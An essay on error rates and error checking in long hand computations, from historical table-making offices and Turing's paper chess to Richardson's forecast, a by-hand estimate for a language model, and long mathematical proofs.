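The factor tables for the first nine million numbers have 141 errors in 2.4 million entries, so more than 99.99% of entries are correct. Each error affects only the people who use that entry, and someone who looks up a hundred entries at random has about a 0.6% chance of getting a wrong one. In a chain of 2.4 million steps, 141 uncorrected errors would almost certainly make the final result wrong.

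An entry may still be used in someone else's calculation, as when the *Nautical Almanac*'s calculators worked from faulty solar and lunar tables. Entries in a table may also depend on each other, because it is often quicker to compute each one from the one before. Taylor's six wrong sines probably arose this way. A table maker can often find an isolated error by differencing, which means repeatedly subtracting neighbouring entries until the error stands out, but an error that passes smoothly from entry to entry is harder to see.

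How far an error spreads through a table depends on the method of computation. The *Opus Palatinum*, a large set of trigonometric tables published in 1596, began its cotangents with a value whose last nine figures were wrong. The error shrank from one entry to the next and disappeared by the 86th page. Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recalculated those pages in 1607, but most copies never received the replacements, and a German editor reprinted the old errors in 1778.

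One table in Buckingham's manual converts degrees to radians in steps of a hundredth of a degree. He built it by adding the same slightly short increment each time, so the error grew. By 18 degrees, the total was more than four units too low in the eighth decimal place. He found the gap by comparing the total with a known value, but did not look for its cause. He raised the last four entries by one, two, three and four units to hide the jump, then kept adding the same increment up to 45 degrees, where the error was more than seven units.

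## Computing offices from de Prony to the Mathematical Tables Project

Buckingham built his conversion table alone, by repeatedly adding the same increment. Offices with many human computers did similar arithmetic on a much larger scale, and could also have some people check others' work. Three such offices were that of the British *Nautical Almanac* (from 1767), Gaspard de Prony's in Paris (in the 1790s), and the Mathematical Tables Project in New York (from 1938). All three used the differences between neighbouring entries to check or build tables.

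### Finding an error by differencing

The cubes of the whole numbers are 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on. Subtracting each cube from the next gives the first differences, subtracting those from each other gives the second differences, and so on. The third differences of the cubes are all 6, and the fourth are all 0. Suppose that someone copying the cubes of 1 to 9 swaps two digits and writes 152 for 5³ instead of 125:

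| | Correct | With 152 for 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512, 729 | 1, 8, 27, 64, 152, 216, 343, 512, 729 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61, 91, 127, 169, 217 | 7, 19, 37, 88, 64, 127, 169, 217 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42, 48 | 12, 18, 51, −24, 63, 42, 48 |
| Third differences | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 33, −75, 87, −21, 6 |
| Fourth differences | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 27, −108, 162, −108, 27 |

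The wrong entry is 27 too large, and the fourth differences are 27 multiplied by 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1. Any single entry that is off by e changes the fourth differences in the same pattern, by e, −4e, 6e, −4e and e. The middle one lines up with the wrong entry, and dividing it by 6 gives the size of the error. A checker can therefore find and correct the mistake without calculating any cubes.

The differences of logarithms and sines never vanish completely, but the higher ones are small and change smoothly, so an isolated error still stands out unless rounding hides it. Each correctly rounded entry can be off by half a unit in the last place, and together these errors can change a fourth difference by as much as 8 units. An entry that is wrong by one unit changes any fourth difference by at most 6, so a checker could easily miss it.

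Differencing also misses any error that is itself smooth. If every entry is too large by the same amount, the differences are exactly right.

### Building a table from differences

Running the subtractions backwards produces a table by addition alone. For the cubes, a worker starts with 1 and its differences 7, 12 and 6. Adding 7 to 1 gives the next cube, 8. Adding 12 to 7 gives the next first difference, 19, and adding 6 to 12 gives the next second difference, 18. The worker repeats the same three additions for each new row and doesn't need to know what a cube is.

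Each entry depends on the earlier ones, so an error carries into the rest of the table. If the worker writes the second difference in the row for 3³ as 25 instead of 24, the next cube is still right, but the five after it come out as 126, 219, 349, 522 and 744, which are too large by 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. If the table went on to 100³, the last entry would be too large by 4,656.

Differencing the finished column barely reveals the error. The last cube is off by 15, but the fourth differences are only 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. In a table of rounded values, a checker could not tell differences this small from the effects of ordinary rounding.

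### De Prony's French tables

De Prony built most of his tables this way. He was a civil engineer in charge of the French land survey, which needed new tables because the revolutionary government had decided to divide the right angle decimally. He said he got the idea of dividing up the work from Adam Smith's account of a pin factory.

*The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (Roegel, 2011) describes three tiers of workers. At the top, five or six mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas and the number of digits. Below them, calculators who knew calculus worked out starting values, wrote them on sheets, and checked the completed sheets. The largest group filled in the sheets using only addition and subtraction.

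De Prony's own figures for the size of that group rose from 60 or 80 in 1801 to between 150 and 200 in 1832. The historian David Grier (2001), in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, gives about 80. But Roegel went through the payrolls and thinks there were never more than 20 or 25.

For every 200th number from 10,000 to 200,000, the calculators supplied the logarithm and its differences up to the sixth. The workers filled in the logarithms between. One worker, Louis Saget, asked for a raise in 1795, claiming to compute 200 logarithms a day, which meant roughly 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions. At that rate, a fast worker could finish one stretch of 200 in about a day.

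Over 200 rows, an error of one unit in a starting first difference grows to 200 units. In a second difference it grows to 19,900, and in a third to about 1.3 million. De Prony allowed for such rounding errors by keeping more decimals in the higher differences. The logarithms had 14 decimals, the first differences 16 and the second differences 18. Even if every starting figure was off by one unit in its last place, the final logarithm would be off by about ten units in the 14th decimal, which was accurate enough for the 12 decimals he wanted.

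The calculators could catch blunders by comparing the last value of each stretch with the next starting value, which they had worked out separately. Each check came after about a thousand operations, so to have an even chance of reaching it without a slip, a worker could get no more than about one in 1,400 wrong.

The Scottish table maker Edward Sang criticised the method in the 1870s because workers did so many steps before they learned whether the result was right. He suspected that they had exchanged sheets and corrected their work from each other's. Sang had never seen the tables, and Roegel thinks he exaggerated, but Sang was right that the method gave workers a reason to cheat.

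### What duplication did for the French tables

Two separate teams did all the additions and subtractions, and the office produced two manuscript copies of the tables. Roegel recomputed the tables and examined samples of both copies. Apart from the logarithms of the first 10,000 numbers, the copies are nearly identical, and when one has an error, the other almost certainly has it too. They also share peculiarities that two workers are unlikely to have produced independently. In some places, someone worked backwards from the next starting value, apparently to hide a mismatch, and the same backward stretch nearly always appears in both copies.

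Roegel's explanation is that someone compared the two calculations, found that they differed, and had one redone until they agreed. This would have removed many slips, but it could also make both copies agree on a wrong figure, as some of the students using double entry did.

Apparently nobody closely compared the two copies of the logarithms of the first 10,000 numbers, so doing the work twice had little value. In one sample, the copies disagree on 114 of 120 values, usually in the last one or two of 19 digits. One copy has most of the sample right, and the other has almost all of it wrong. These errors were much too small to affect the 12 decimals that de Prony needed, but Legendre later published part of the better copy with its errors.

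Repeating the additions could not reveal mistakes in the starting values either. De Prony's formula for the sixth difference left out a small term, so the value was wrong by about one unit in the last place near the start of the main table. This did almost no harm, but both teams would have received the same wrong number. Sang preferred to calculate each logarithm in two ways. In *Remarks on the Great Logarithmic and Trigonometrical Tables*, he explains that he connected each prime number with two separate sets of other primes, so that a mistake in one set would make the results disagree.

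The plan also left some choices about rounding to the staff. Some sheets show each difference rounded before the next addition, while others carry an extra digit. Roegel recomputed the stretch from 10,200 to 10,400 both ways and found that rounding first makes the last logarithm wrong by 40 units in the 14th decimal, compared with only 3 when the extra digit is carried. Two careful workers could therefore get different results without either making a slip, and anyone comparing their results would wrongly suspect a mistake.

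The finished tables were nearly always accurate to the intended 12 decimals, but people sometimes relied on digits beyond that. In 1858 the engineer Pierre Lefort used the tables to check Vlacq's ten-place logarithms. The manuscript's logarithm of 26,188 has the digits 5014 after the tenth decimal, so Lefort rounded up and marked Vlacq's value as wrong. The true digits are 4996, so Vlacq's value was correct.

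The government hired eight correctors in 1795 to check the printed proofs, but the collapse of the paper currency stopped the printing. The full tables never appeared, so they never had the thousands of users who found errors in other tables.

### The *Nautical Almanac*'s comparers

The *Nautical Almanac* had used duplicate calculation for a quarter of a century before de Prony began. The historian Mary Croarken describes its system in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2007). Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, employed 35 human computers between 1767 and 1811. They worked at home for piece rates, most of them part-time.

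Maskelyne had each computer carry out whole calculations instead of dividing up the arithmetic as de Prony did. A single figure could take up to 12 look-ups in other tables and 14 arithmetical operations. Two computers worked on each month of the almanac, using the same written rules and the same set of books. A third person, the comparer, looked for disagreements and sent back corrections. The comparer also worked out a few typical values independently, in case both computers had made the same mistake.

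For the Moon's position, Maskelyne combined this system with differencing. One computer calculated the position at noon each day, and the other at midnight. The comparer merged the two lists and took sixth differences, which magnify an error in a single entry up to 20 times. If one computer made a persistent mistake, so that all the noon positions were too large by the same amount, the sixth differences would swing up and down by 32 times that amount. The computers received the list back only after it had passed this check, and then used it to work out the Moon's position every three hours and its distances from the stars.

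In 1770 the comparer Malachy Hitchens noticed that the tables from two computers, Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins, were too similar. Both lived in London and went to the same coffee house, and they had been copying each other's work. Maskelyne dismissed them and made them pay for the comparer's extra work. From then on, he tried to assign each month's calculations to people who lived far apart.

Hitchens could detect the copying because two honest computers normally made different mistakes. By the same standard, de Prony's matching manuscripts would have looked suspicious, although thorough comparison can also make manuscripts match.

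The two computers worked far apart but used the same books, so they were not fully independent. If both looked up the same wrong figure in the solar and lunar tables, they would agree on a wrong answer. Baily later found hundreds of such errors. Maskelyne's broadest protection against shared errors was to compare the almanac each year with its French counterpart and publish corrections.

Croarken notes that repeating a calculation is not the best way to find errors, but she thinks the system worked well in practice. She attributes the almanac's reputation for accuracy to Maskelyne's training and to the checks, including differencing, that the computers made before sending in their work. Some computers became very experienced. Mary Edwards worked on the almanac for more than 40 years, doing the calculations officially assigned to her husband until he died in 1784 and then continuing under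 her own name.

### The Mathematical Tables Project's workers

Grier (1998) reports in *The Math Tables Project of the Work Projects Administration* that most computing offices before 1938 employed educated assistants who could work independently. The Mathematical Tables Project instead relied on unskilled workers. It began in January 1938 as a relief project of the Works Progress Administration, which created jobs for the unemployed during the Depression. At its peak, it had about 450 human computers. Arnold Lowan directed the project, and Gertrude Blanch led the mathematics.

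Desk calculators were already fairly common, but the workers used pencil and paper because the agency wanted to employ as many people as possible and, as Grier explains, required labour-intensive methods. NIST's *Prehistory*, a history by the American standards institute, says the project had a few second-hand adding machines, which its leaders used to calculate starting values and check results. Some workers may have had machines later, since the Christian Science Monitor puts the staff in 1940 at more than 300, half of them using paper and pencil.

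Blanch had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent 14 years in clerical jobs. She led a planning committee that broke each calculation into simple operations and set them out on worksheets. MAA's *mathematics for the unemployed* puts the number of mathematicians at 12, or about one for every 38 human computers.

The planners gave different operations to different groups. Most people only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and only one or two did division. Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005) reports that most of the recruits did not understand division and some did not grasp negative numbers.

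The planners used black pencil for positive numbers and red for negative ones. According to a notice on the wall, two black numbers made a black number and two red numbers made a red one. If a sum had one black number and one red, the adders handed the sheet to Group 2. An adder therefore never had to decide whether to subtract or what sign the answer should have.

This arrangement was close to the one Turing described, in which a person does one step and leaves a note for the next worker. The adders did not choose the formula, the number of digits or the order of operations, and they did not need to know what the table was for. They had far less to misunderstand than Knight and Leveson's programmers, although a wrong formula from the committee would still have made everyone's results wrong.

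Splitting up the work also added a source of error, because each time a sheet changed hands, someone could misread another person's figures. A worker who didn't know what the numbers meant was unlikely to notice an absurd result. The project therefore needed checks that didn't require anyone to understand the whole calculation.

### How the Mathematical Tables Project checked its work

Rankin's *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* says the worksheets let people check each other's figures before supervisors and finally Blanch reviewed them. According to the National Security Agency's history, *The Mathematical Tables Project*, completed calculations went to a separate group for error checking. Grier compares Blanch's methods to accounting, because the procedures themselves would reveal many mistakes. He also says a few workers deliberately obstructed the calculations,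 which was another reason not to rely on everyone being careful.

The project's table of natural logarithms, published in four volumes in 1941, shows how this worked. It gives the logarithms of the whole numbers up to 99,999, and of the decimals up to 10 in steps of 0.0001, all to 16 places. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, explains that the staff started from a table by Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, which Vega had reprinted in 1794. They found the logarithms of other composite numbers by adding the logarithms of their factors. For a larger prime n, they used

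ln n = ½[ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] + 1/(2n² − 1).

The first prime that needed this formula was 10,037. Its neighbours are 10,036 (4 × 13 × 193) and 10,038 (2 × 3 × 7 × 239), so the staff could work out both logarithms from Wolfram's. The remaining terms of the full formula are too small to matter at 20 decimals.

This method made errors easier to find than de Prony's did. If the logarithm of 193 were wrong, the whole error would carry over to the logarithm of 10,036 and half of it to that of 10,037, but most of the entries around them would still be right. The error would show clearly in the differences, whereas a slip in one of de Prony's differences could spread smoothly through the rest of the stretch.

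The staff computed to 20 decimals and differenced the results before rounding them to 16. Rounding at the 20th decimal would have hidden only errors in the last few digits, and they were about to discard most of those digits. They then differenced the 16-decimal values, which could reveal mistakes made in rounding or copying. They also compared their results with Wolfram's table and found 13 wrong logarithms in it, most or all of them misprints.

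Another check used the relation between the volumes. The logarithm of 1.2345 is the logarithm of 12,345 minus 4 ln 10, and the staff produced the two volumes of decimals by subtracting this constant throughout. They then added the entries in groups of ten. Each group's sum in one set of volumes had to differ from the matching sum in the other by exactly 40 ln 10, or about 92.1034. This would catch a mistake in subtracting, but not a logarithm that was wrong before the subtraction, because the same error would be in both sums.

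The staff of the Mathematical Tables Project checked their natural logarithms against a table of ordinary logarithms to 20 decimals that Alexander Thompson was publishing in Britain. He had completed the ranges from 10,000 to 20,000 and from 30,000 to 100,000. The staff added his logarithms in groups of ten, so that they needed only one multiplication by ln 10 per group to convert to natural logarithms, and compared each result with the corresponding sum from their own table. The comparison covered about 80,000 entries and found no errors in either table.

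### Whether the published tables were almost free of errors

The NSA's history says that "few, if any, errors were ever found" in the project's publications, but it gives no count or list of corrections. The comparison with Thompson is much better evidence. At Taylor's error rate of one in 34,000 entries, about 2.4 of these 80,000 entries would have been wrong, and the chance of finding no errors would have been about 10%. At the factor tables' rate of one in 17,000, the chance would have been under 1%. The project's logarithms were therefore probably more accurate than the best of the older tables with known error counts, though the comparison does not rule out Taylor's rate.

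But this was one of at least 28 volumes, and many of the others contained more complicated functions, with no table like Thompson's to compare them with. The check would also have missed two errors that cancelled within a group of ten, and any mistakes made later in printing.

Users could report errors to the journal *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation*. Grier writes that it published lists of errata and that Blanch regularly contributed to it. Counting its corrections to all of the project's volumes would properly test the NSA's claim, as long as the count separated wrong digits from last-place rounding.

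The logarithm table could mislead a user even where the calculations were right. The logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, but the table shows the sign only on every fifth entry and omits it when the whole-number part changes. The logarithm of 0.0004 therefore appears as 7.824… instead of −7.824…. Roegel found only one place where the staff broke this rule and printed the sign.

### How much of the work was checking

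Roegel estimates that de Prony's workers needed about 8,000 person-days to calculate roughly 400,000 values twice. The second calculation accounts for about 4,000 of those days, and the calculators spent further time checking the sheets. At the *Nautical Almanac*, duplication also took about half of the computers' time, except for the Moon's positions at noon and midnight. The comparer's work took additional time.

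We can roughly estimate how much of the Mathematical Tables Project's arithmetic was checking from the logarithm table. About nine in ten numbers up to 100,000 are composite, and each of their logarithms took as little as one addition. If a prime took as much work as 15 additions because of the long division, the average was about 2.4 additions per entry. If the staff took differences up to the fourth, they checked each entry with four subtractions at 20 decimals, four more at 16, and an addition for the group sums. Checking would then have made up about four fifths of the arithmetic. The true share depends on how far they took the differences and how much of the checking they did by machine.

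That is a larger share than in Ferguson's routine for π, where checking took a little over half of the steps. But it is still only about five times the work of calculating the table once, and the project had more workers than it needed. Voting on every step at an error rate of 1% would have taken about four times the work for a chain of a million steps.

Differencing checks each answer against its neighbours, so, unlike voting, it does not require anyone to calculate the answer again. It works only when neighbouring results follow a smooth pattern. The successive states of most computations do not, so a person copying them by hand would have to repeat steps or find some other relation to test.

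## People running a machine's program by hand

A few people have carried out procedures by hand that machines later ran. In two cases, researchers have since repeated the work on a computer, so we can see where the people made mistakes and whether the mistakes mattered.

### Turing's paper chess

In 1948 Turing and David Champernowne wrote rules that a future computer could use to play chess. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) describes the rules and what happened when Turing followed them himself.

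The rules give every position a score. A pawn counts for 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. The score also includes smaller amounts that depend on where the pieces stand. For instance, most pieces add the square root of the number of moves they can make. The player looks three half-moves ahead (a move, the reply and the next move), follows any exchange of captures to its end, and picks the move that leads to the best score.

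In 1952 Turing played this way with pencil and paper against a colleague, Alick Glennie, who won in 29 moves. Friedel and Kasparov say in one place that each move took Turing fifteen to twenty minutes, and in another that it took more than half an hour. The game therefore took at least seven hours of calculation, and perhaps fifteen.

The chess software company ChessBase turned Turing's rules into a program in 2004. The program chose different moves from Turing's at ten points in the game according to the article's text, or eleven according to the annotated game. After looking for a mistake in the program for weeks, the company asked Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, for help. He wrote his own version from Turing's description, and it produced most of the same differences. Friedel then consulted Donald Michie, Turing's wartime colleague, who told him to stop looking for a bug in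 the program and "look for it in Alan Turing".

The first difference is on the first move. Turing moved the pawn in front of his king two squares (e4), whereas the program moves it one square (e3). Only two parts of the score differ between these moves. A pawn earns 0.2 for each square it advances. The player also imagines a queen on the king's square, counts the squares it could reach, and subtracts the square root of that number, because an exposed king is in danger:

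| | One square (e3) | Two squares (e4) |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn's advance | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| King's exposure | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Total | −0.8 | −1.0 |

The one-square move scores 0.2 higher than the move Turing played. His score for the move he played is correct, but he noted beside it that every other move scored lower. Mathias Feist, who wrote the ChessBase program, thinks that Turing never calculated the alternative. As a chess player, Turing knew that the king's safety hardly matters at the start, so he probably saw only that the pawn would advance less.

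Turing must have taken many such shortcuts. There are 8,902 possible sequences of three half-moves from the starting position, and to examine them all in the half hour he took per move, he would have had to get through about five a second. Friedel and Kasparov compare his shortcuts to alpha–beta pruning, a method that later chess programs used to skip unnecessary calculations. But alpha–beta pruning never changes which move is chosen, because it drops a move only after calculation has shown that it can't be the best. Turing dropped moves by judgement, and this changed the result on the first move.

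He also made mistakes that look more like slips. Following the captures to the end, as the rules require, shows that his fifth and fifteenth moves each lose a pawn. Champernowne, who helped him during the game, recalled that they were "a bit slapdash about all this" because the arithmetic was so tedious.

According to the annotated game, Turing departed from the program on two of his first 14 moves and nine of his last 15. If the departures had been spread at random, two or fewer would have fallen in the first 14 moves in only about one game in 70. Friedel suspected that Turing was getting tired, but the positions were also becoming more complicated, and one game isn't enough to separate the two causes.

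On his last move, Turing took a pawn with his queen. Glennie's reply trapped the queen in front of the king, and Turing resigned. The former world champion Garry Kasparov later said in a lecture that the machine had blundered its queen. But the ChessBase program moves a rook instead, so the worst move of the game was probably Turing's own mistake.

The two reconstructions could share a misreading of the rules, as Knight and Leveson's programmers shared misreadings of their specification. A shared misreading seems unlikely to explain most of the differences, because the ChessBase program often gives exactly the same scores in the opening as Turing did.

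Repeating each calculation and keeping the most common answer would have removed most of the slips. It would have helped less with the shortcuts, because a second chess player would probably have dismissed the same moves. Someone who knew nothing about chess strategy would have had no reason to skip them.

### Richardson's weather forecast

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson worked much more carefully. He calculated a weather forecast in France during the First World War, between trips to the front as a volunteer ambulance driver, and published it in 1922. According to American Scientist (2007), he divided the air over part of Europe into 25 columns, each about 200 kilometres across and five layers deep, and started from observations made at 7 a.m. on 20 May 1910. He used the laws of physics to work out how the air would move.

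*Richardson's forecast*, a chapter of a book by the meteorologist Peter Lynch, explains that the result was only twenty numbers, which gave the changes in pressure, wind, moisture and temperature at two points in Germany over six hours. Richardson organised the work on 23 forms and did every calculation twice to catch errors. He multiplied with a slide rule, which gave three significant figures, and used five-figure logarithms for the more sensitive terms.

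Richardson wrote that drawing up the forms and doing the calculation took him "the best part of six weeks". Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, doubts that he meant six ordinary weeks. Richardson estimated that 32 practised people, each working ten times as fast as he had, would need three hours to do the same job. At his own speed, Richardson would have needed 960 hours, or 40 days without sleep. Lynch thinks Richardson more likely spent about ten hours a week on it for two years.

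Richardson's forecast was that the surface pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal atmospheric pressure. In fact it hardly changed. Lynch wrote a computer program that follows Richardson's method and ran it on the same data. He then ran it again after adjusting the data so that the winds and pressures balanced each other. Lynch, in *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, compares the results, in hectopascals over six hours:

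| Height | Richardson | Program, same data | Program, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 km | 48.3 | 48.5 | −0.2 |
| 7.2 km | 77.0 | 76.7 | −2.6 |
| 4.2 km | 103.2 | 102.1 | −3.0 |
| 2.0 km | 126.5 | 124.5 | −3.1 |
| Surface | 145.1 | 145.4 | −0.9 |

The program reproduced Richardson's wrong answer almost exactly, so arithmetic errors did not cause it. Lynch found some minor slips, but they had no significant effect. He doesn't say how many, and he left a full analysis of the 23 forms to others, so we can't work out an error rate.

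The fault came from the starting data. Surface pressure depends on the difference between the air flowing into and out of the column above. *Richardson's Forecast* (Lynch, 2004) gives the example of a square of land 15 kilometres across. If the wind keeps blowing in on one side one metre per second faster than it leaves on the other, the pressure doubles in about four hours. These flows nearly cancel in the real atmosphere, but Richardson's data had air piling up in all five layers at once. He made the error worse by assuming that the rate of change at one moment would last for six hours.

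Doing the arithmetic twice could not have revealed any of this, because both calculations started from the same data. Richardson still came close to the right diagnosis when he blamed errors in the wind observations and called his result "a fairly correct deduction from a somewhat unnatural initial distribution".

### The Logic Theorist on index cards

In January 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried out the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in logic, with people in place of a computer. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reprints Simon's recollection of the evening. He and Newell wrote each part of the program in English on an index card, and made more cards for the contents of its memory, such as the axioms. They gave the cards to some graduate students, Simon's wife and his three children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen. Each person acted only when a person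 one level above them in the program called on them.

The group proved the theorems they tried. Simon doesn't mention how many steps or how much time this took, or whether anyone made a mistake. In July 1956 Newell and Simon took 65 pages to describe the program in *The Logic Theory Machine*, so the cards may have left some details to the common sense of the people holding them.

The group's success is also weak evidence that they made no slips. A slip might have sent them down a dead end, but they could still have found a valid proof afterwards, since a proof only needs each line to follow from earlier ones. Their success also depended heavily on which theorems Newell and Simon chose. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic, so even a run without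 slips would have failed on some of them.

Someone who gave up on a similar attempt would probably not have written about it, so we can't tell from these three cases how often such attempts succeed. The cases show that children can carry out parts of a program for an evening, and that one person can keep a calculation essentially correct over hundreds of hours. But none includes a per-step error rate, and none is anywhere near a million steps long.

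### A language model by hand

For a much longer program, such as a language model, we can only make an estimate. A language model produces text one word fragment at a time. For each fragment, it repeatedly multiplies numbers representing the text so far by its parameters, which are fixed numbers set during training, and adds up the products. Each fragment takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter.

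The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters. Many current models are more than a thousand times larger. If a person did one multiplication and addition every minute without rest, producing a single fragment of text with the small model would take about 236 years.

Suppose that the person gets 1% of these steps wrong, about the rate at which Barchard and Pace's students mistyped entries. By the voting formula, a margin of four would give only a 28% chance of getting all 124 million steps right. A margin of five raises this to 98.7%, at a cost of 5.1 attempts per step. The table shows how this and some other changes affect the total:

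| Assumptions | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One fragment, no errors, no rest | 236 years |
| One fragment, 1% error rate with voting, no rest | 1,200 years |
| The same, in 40-hour weeks | 5,100 years |
| 100 fragments, 1% error rate with voting, no rest | 144,000 years |

Errors multiply the time needed by about five, and sleep and weekends multiply it by about four. The number of steps matters far more. A processor that did two billion of these operations a second would produce the fragment in about a sixteenth of a second, so the person would be about 120 billion times slower even without mistakes. Going from one fragment to a hundred multiplies the steps by a hundred but raises the voting margin only from five to six.

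The most doubtful simplification is counting a whole multiplication as one step. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes perhaps twenty single-digit operations. If a person got 1% of those wrong, about 18% of the multiplications would be wrong, and voting on whole multiplications would need a margin of 15. One fragment would then take about 5,600 years. Voting on each digit would need fewer repetitions but more comparisons.

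The estimate also leaves out finding the parameters in a book, comparing the votes, and some operations harder than multiplication. Before producing its first new fragment, the model has to process every fragment of the text it is given, each of which takes a similar amount of work.

A team could share the work, since many of the multiplications don't depend on each other. Richardson imagined a hall of 64,000 human computers working fast enough to keep up with the weather. That many people could finish one fragment in about a week if they could divide the 1,200 years of work evenly. Lynch calculates that Richardson's scheme would have needed 204,800 people to cover the globe, and over a million to get usefully ahead of the weather.

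### Which slips change the result

The estimate assumes that every step must be right, but some procedures can give the right result despite an error. On his tenth move, Turing's score was 2.4 where the ChessBase program gives 1.7, and on his thirteenth it was −1.5 instead of −1.6. He still chose the same move as the program both times. The rules use the scores only to rank the moves, so an error matters only if it changes which move comes first.

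Richardson's slips were harmless partly because his answer was so far off. His figures differ from Lynch's by up to 2.0 hectopascals, because of slips or rounding. That matters little in a forecast of 145 hectopascals, but with balanced data the answer should have been −0.9, and errors of the same size could have turned that small fall in pressure into a rise.

A language model tolerates small errors for much the same reason as Turing's rules. It gives every possible fragment a score, and the highest score is usually far enough ahead that a slight change doesn't affect which fragment is chosen. Each intermediate number is also a sum of hundreds of products, so a small error in one product has little effect. Engineers can therefore round the parameters to eight or even four binary digits, usually with little loss of quality. Four binary digits can represent only 16 values, so rounding this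 far would make the multiplications much easier to do by hand.

A computation that tolerates rounding may not tolerate blunders. Misreading 0.31 as 0.32 would rarely matter, but if a worker lost the decimal point and wrote 31, that one product could outweigh all the others in the sum. The largest errors are also the easiest to notice, and workers could catch many of them by redoing any result outside its usual range.

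If only some of the slips that survive voting would change the chosen fragment, the workers can use a smaller margin. Each row of this table gives about a 99% chance of choosing the right fragment, at a 1% error rate:

| Share of slips that change the fragment | Voting margin | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 1,200 years |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 960 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 720 years |
| 1 in a million | 2 | 480 years |
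| 1 in 100 million | 1 (no repetition) | 236 years |

Even a very tolerant procedure therefore saves the workers at most four fifths of their labour. The last two rows are also optimistic, because they leave at least 12,000 slips in the calculation, which could do harm together even if each is harmless alone.

Tolerance of errors matters more for mistakes in the book of parameters, because voting would not remove them. If the book were as accurate as Taylor's logarithms, with one error in 34,000 entries, it would contain about 3,600 wrong parameters. The workers would be depending on none of these being large enough to matter.

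If a wrong fragment goes unnoticed, it becomes part of the text from which the model calculates the next one. The copy may then move further from the original, just as Turing's game differed from the program's from the first move. Whether this counts as failure depends on the purpose of the copy, since a different word is sometimes just as good. Turing agreed with the program on 18 of his 29 moves. Some of the other eleven were reasonable, but one lost his queen.

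## Long mathematical proofs

People can carry out a program by hand without understanding the steps, because someone has already broken the work into small operations. Mathematicians write proofs in much larger steps. Each statement in a proof follows from earlier ones or from the starting assumptions, but readers often have to fill in several lines of reasoning to see why. A checker therefore has to understand the argument, and two checkers may both accept a step that doesn't follow.

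Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* that people treat proofs as models of certainty, even though the risk of error rises steeply as an argument gets longer. If one page in a thousand contained an error, a 10,000-page proof would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being free of errors. The true rate is unknown. According to the essay *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, there is little evidence beyond anecdotes about how often published proofs are wrong.

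### How mathematicians come to trust a theorem

The mathematician Philip Davis (1972), in *Fidelity in Mathematical Discourse*, concluded that a proof has "only probabilistic validity", whether a person or a machine checks it. He thought people and machines had roughly the same chance of error when compared with cosmic probabilities. But a computer routinely gets billions of steps right in a row, which no person does, and this difference matters a great deal in long arguments. Davis also thought that mathematics partly resembles an experimental science, in which people find errors by repeating and using results.

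De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, described how mathematicians test a new proof. Its author first explains it to colleagues, then circulates a draft and submits it to a journal. Readers who believe the proof put it in their own terms, generalise it and use the theorem in other work, where a false result may lead to a contradiction. Mathematicians also find new proofs of some theorems. Gauss found at least half a dozen for his law of quadratic reciprocity, a result about remainders, and there are now more than fifty.

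A false theorem is unlikely to survive close attention from other mathematicians, but few theorems receive it. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which others ignore. An error in an ignored theorem can go unnoticed for decades, as Shanks's wrong digits of pi did.

Even close checking may not reveal an error in a long proof. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese team who published contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an object that topologists use to classify shapes. Both proofs involved long calculations. The teams exchanged proofs, and each had a strong motive to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. A third team then produced a proof that agreed with the Americans. Two of the three proofs now agreed, but the faulty step was still unidentified.

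### The classification of finite simple groups

The best-known very long proof is that of the classification theorem for finite simple groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the rotations of a cube, where doing one rotation after another gives a third. A simple group doesn't break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number doesn't factor into smaller numbers. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

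In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell describe how more than a hundred mathematicians produced the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to managing the project, estimated in 1980 that the proof filled 300 to 500 papers and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. By 1994 he and two colleagues had raised the page estimate to between 10,000 and 15,000, and no one has read the whole proof.

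Some parts had few careful readers, or perhaps none. A reviewer of one 260-page paper admitted that he had not read or followed all the details. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter, and told an interviewer who asked about it that the journal's referee couldn't follow the paper either. In these cases, the group theorists relied partly on the authors' reputations.

Gorenstein announced that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete as of February 1981, but one of its main cases, the quasithin groups, had no complete proof. Solomon, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, explains that mathematicians divide the problem into four parts by whether a group is of small or large type and of odd or even type. The quasithin groups are those of small even type.

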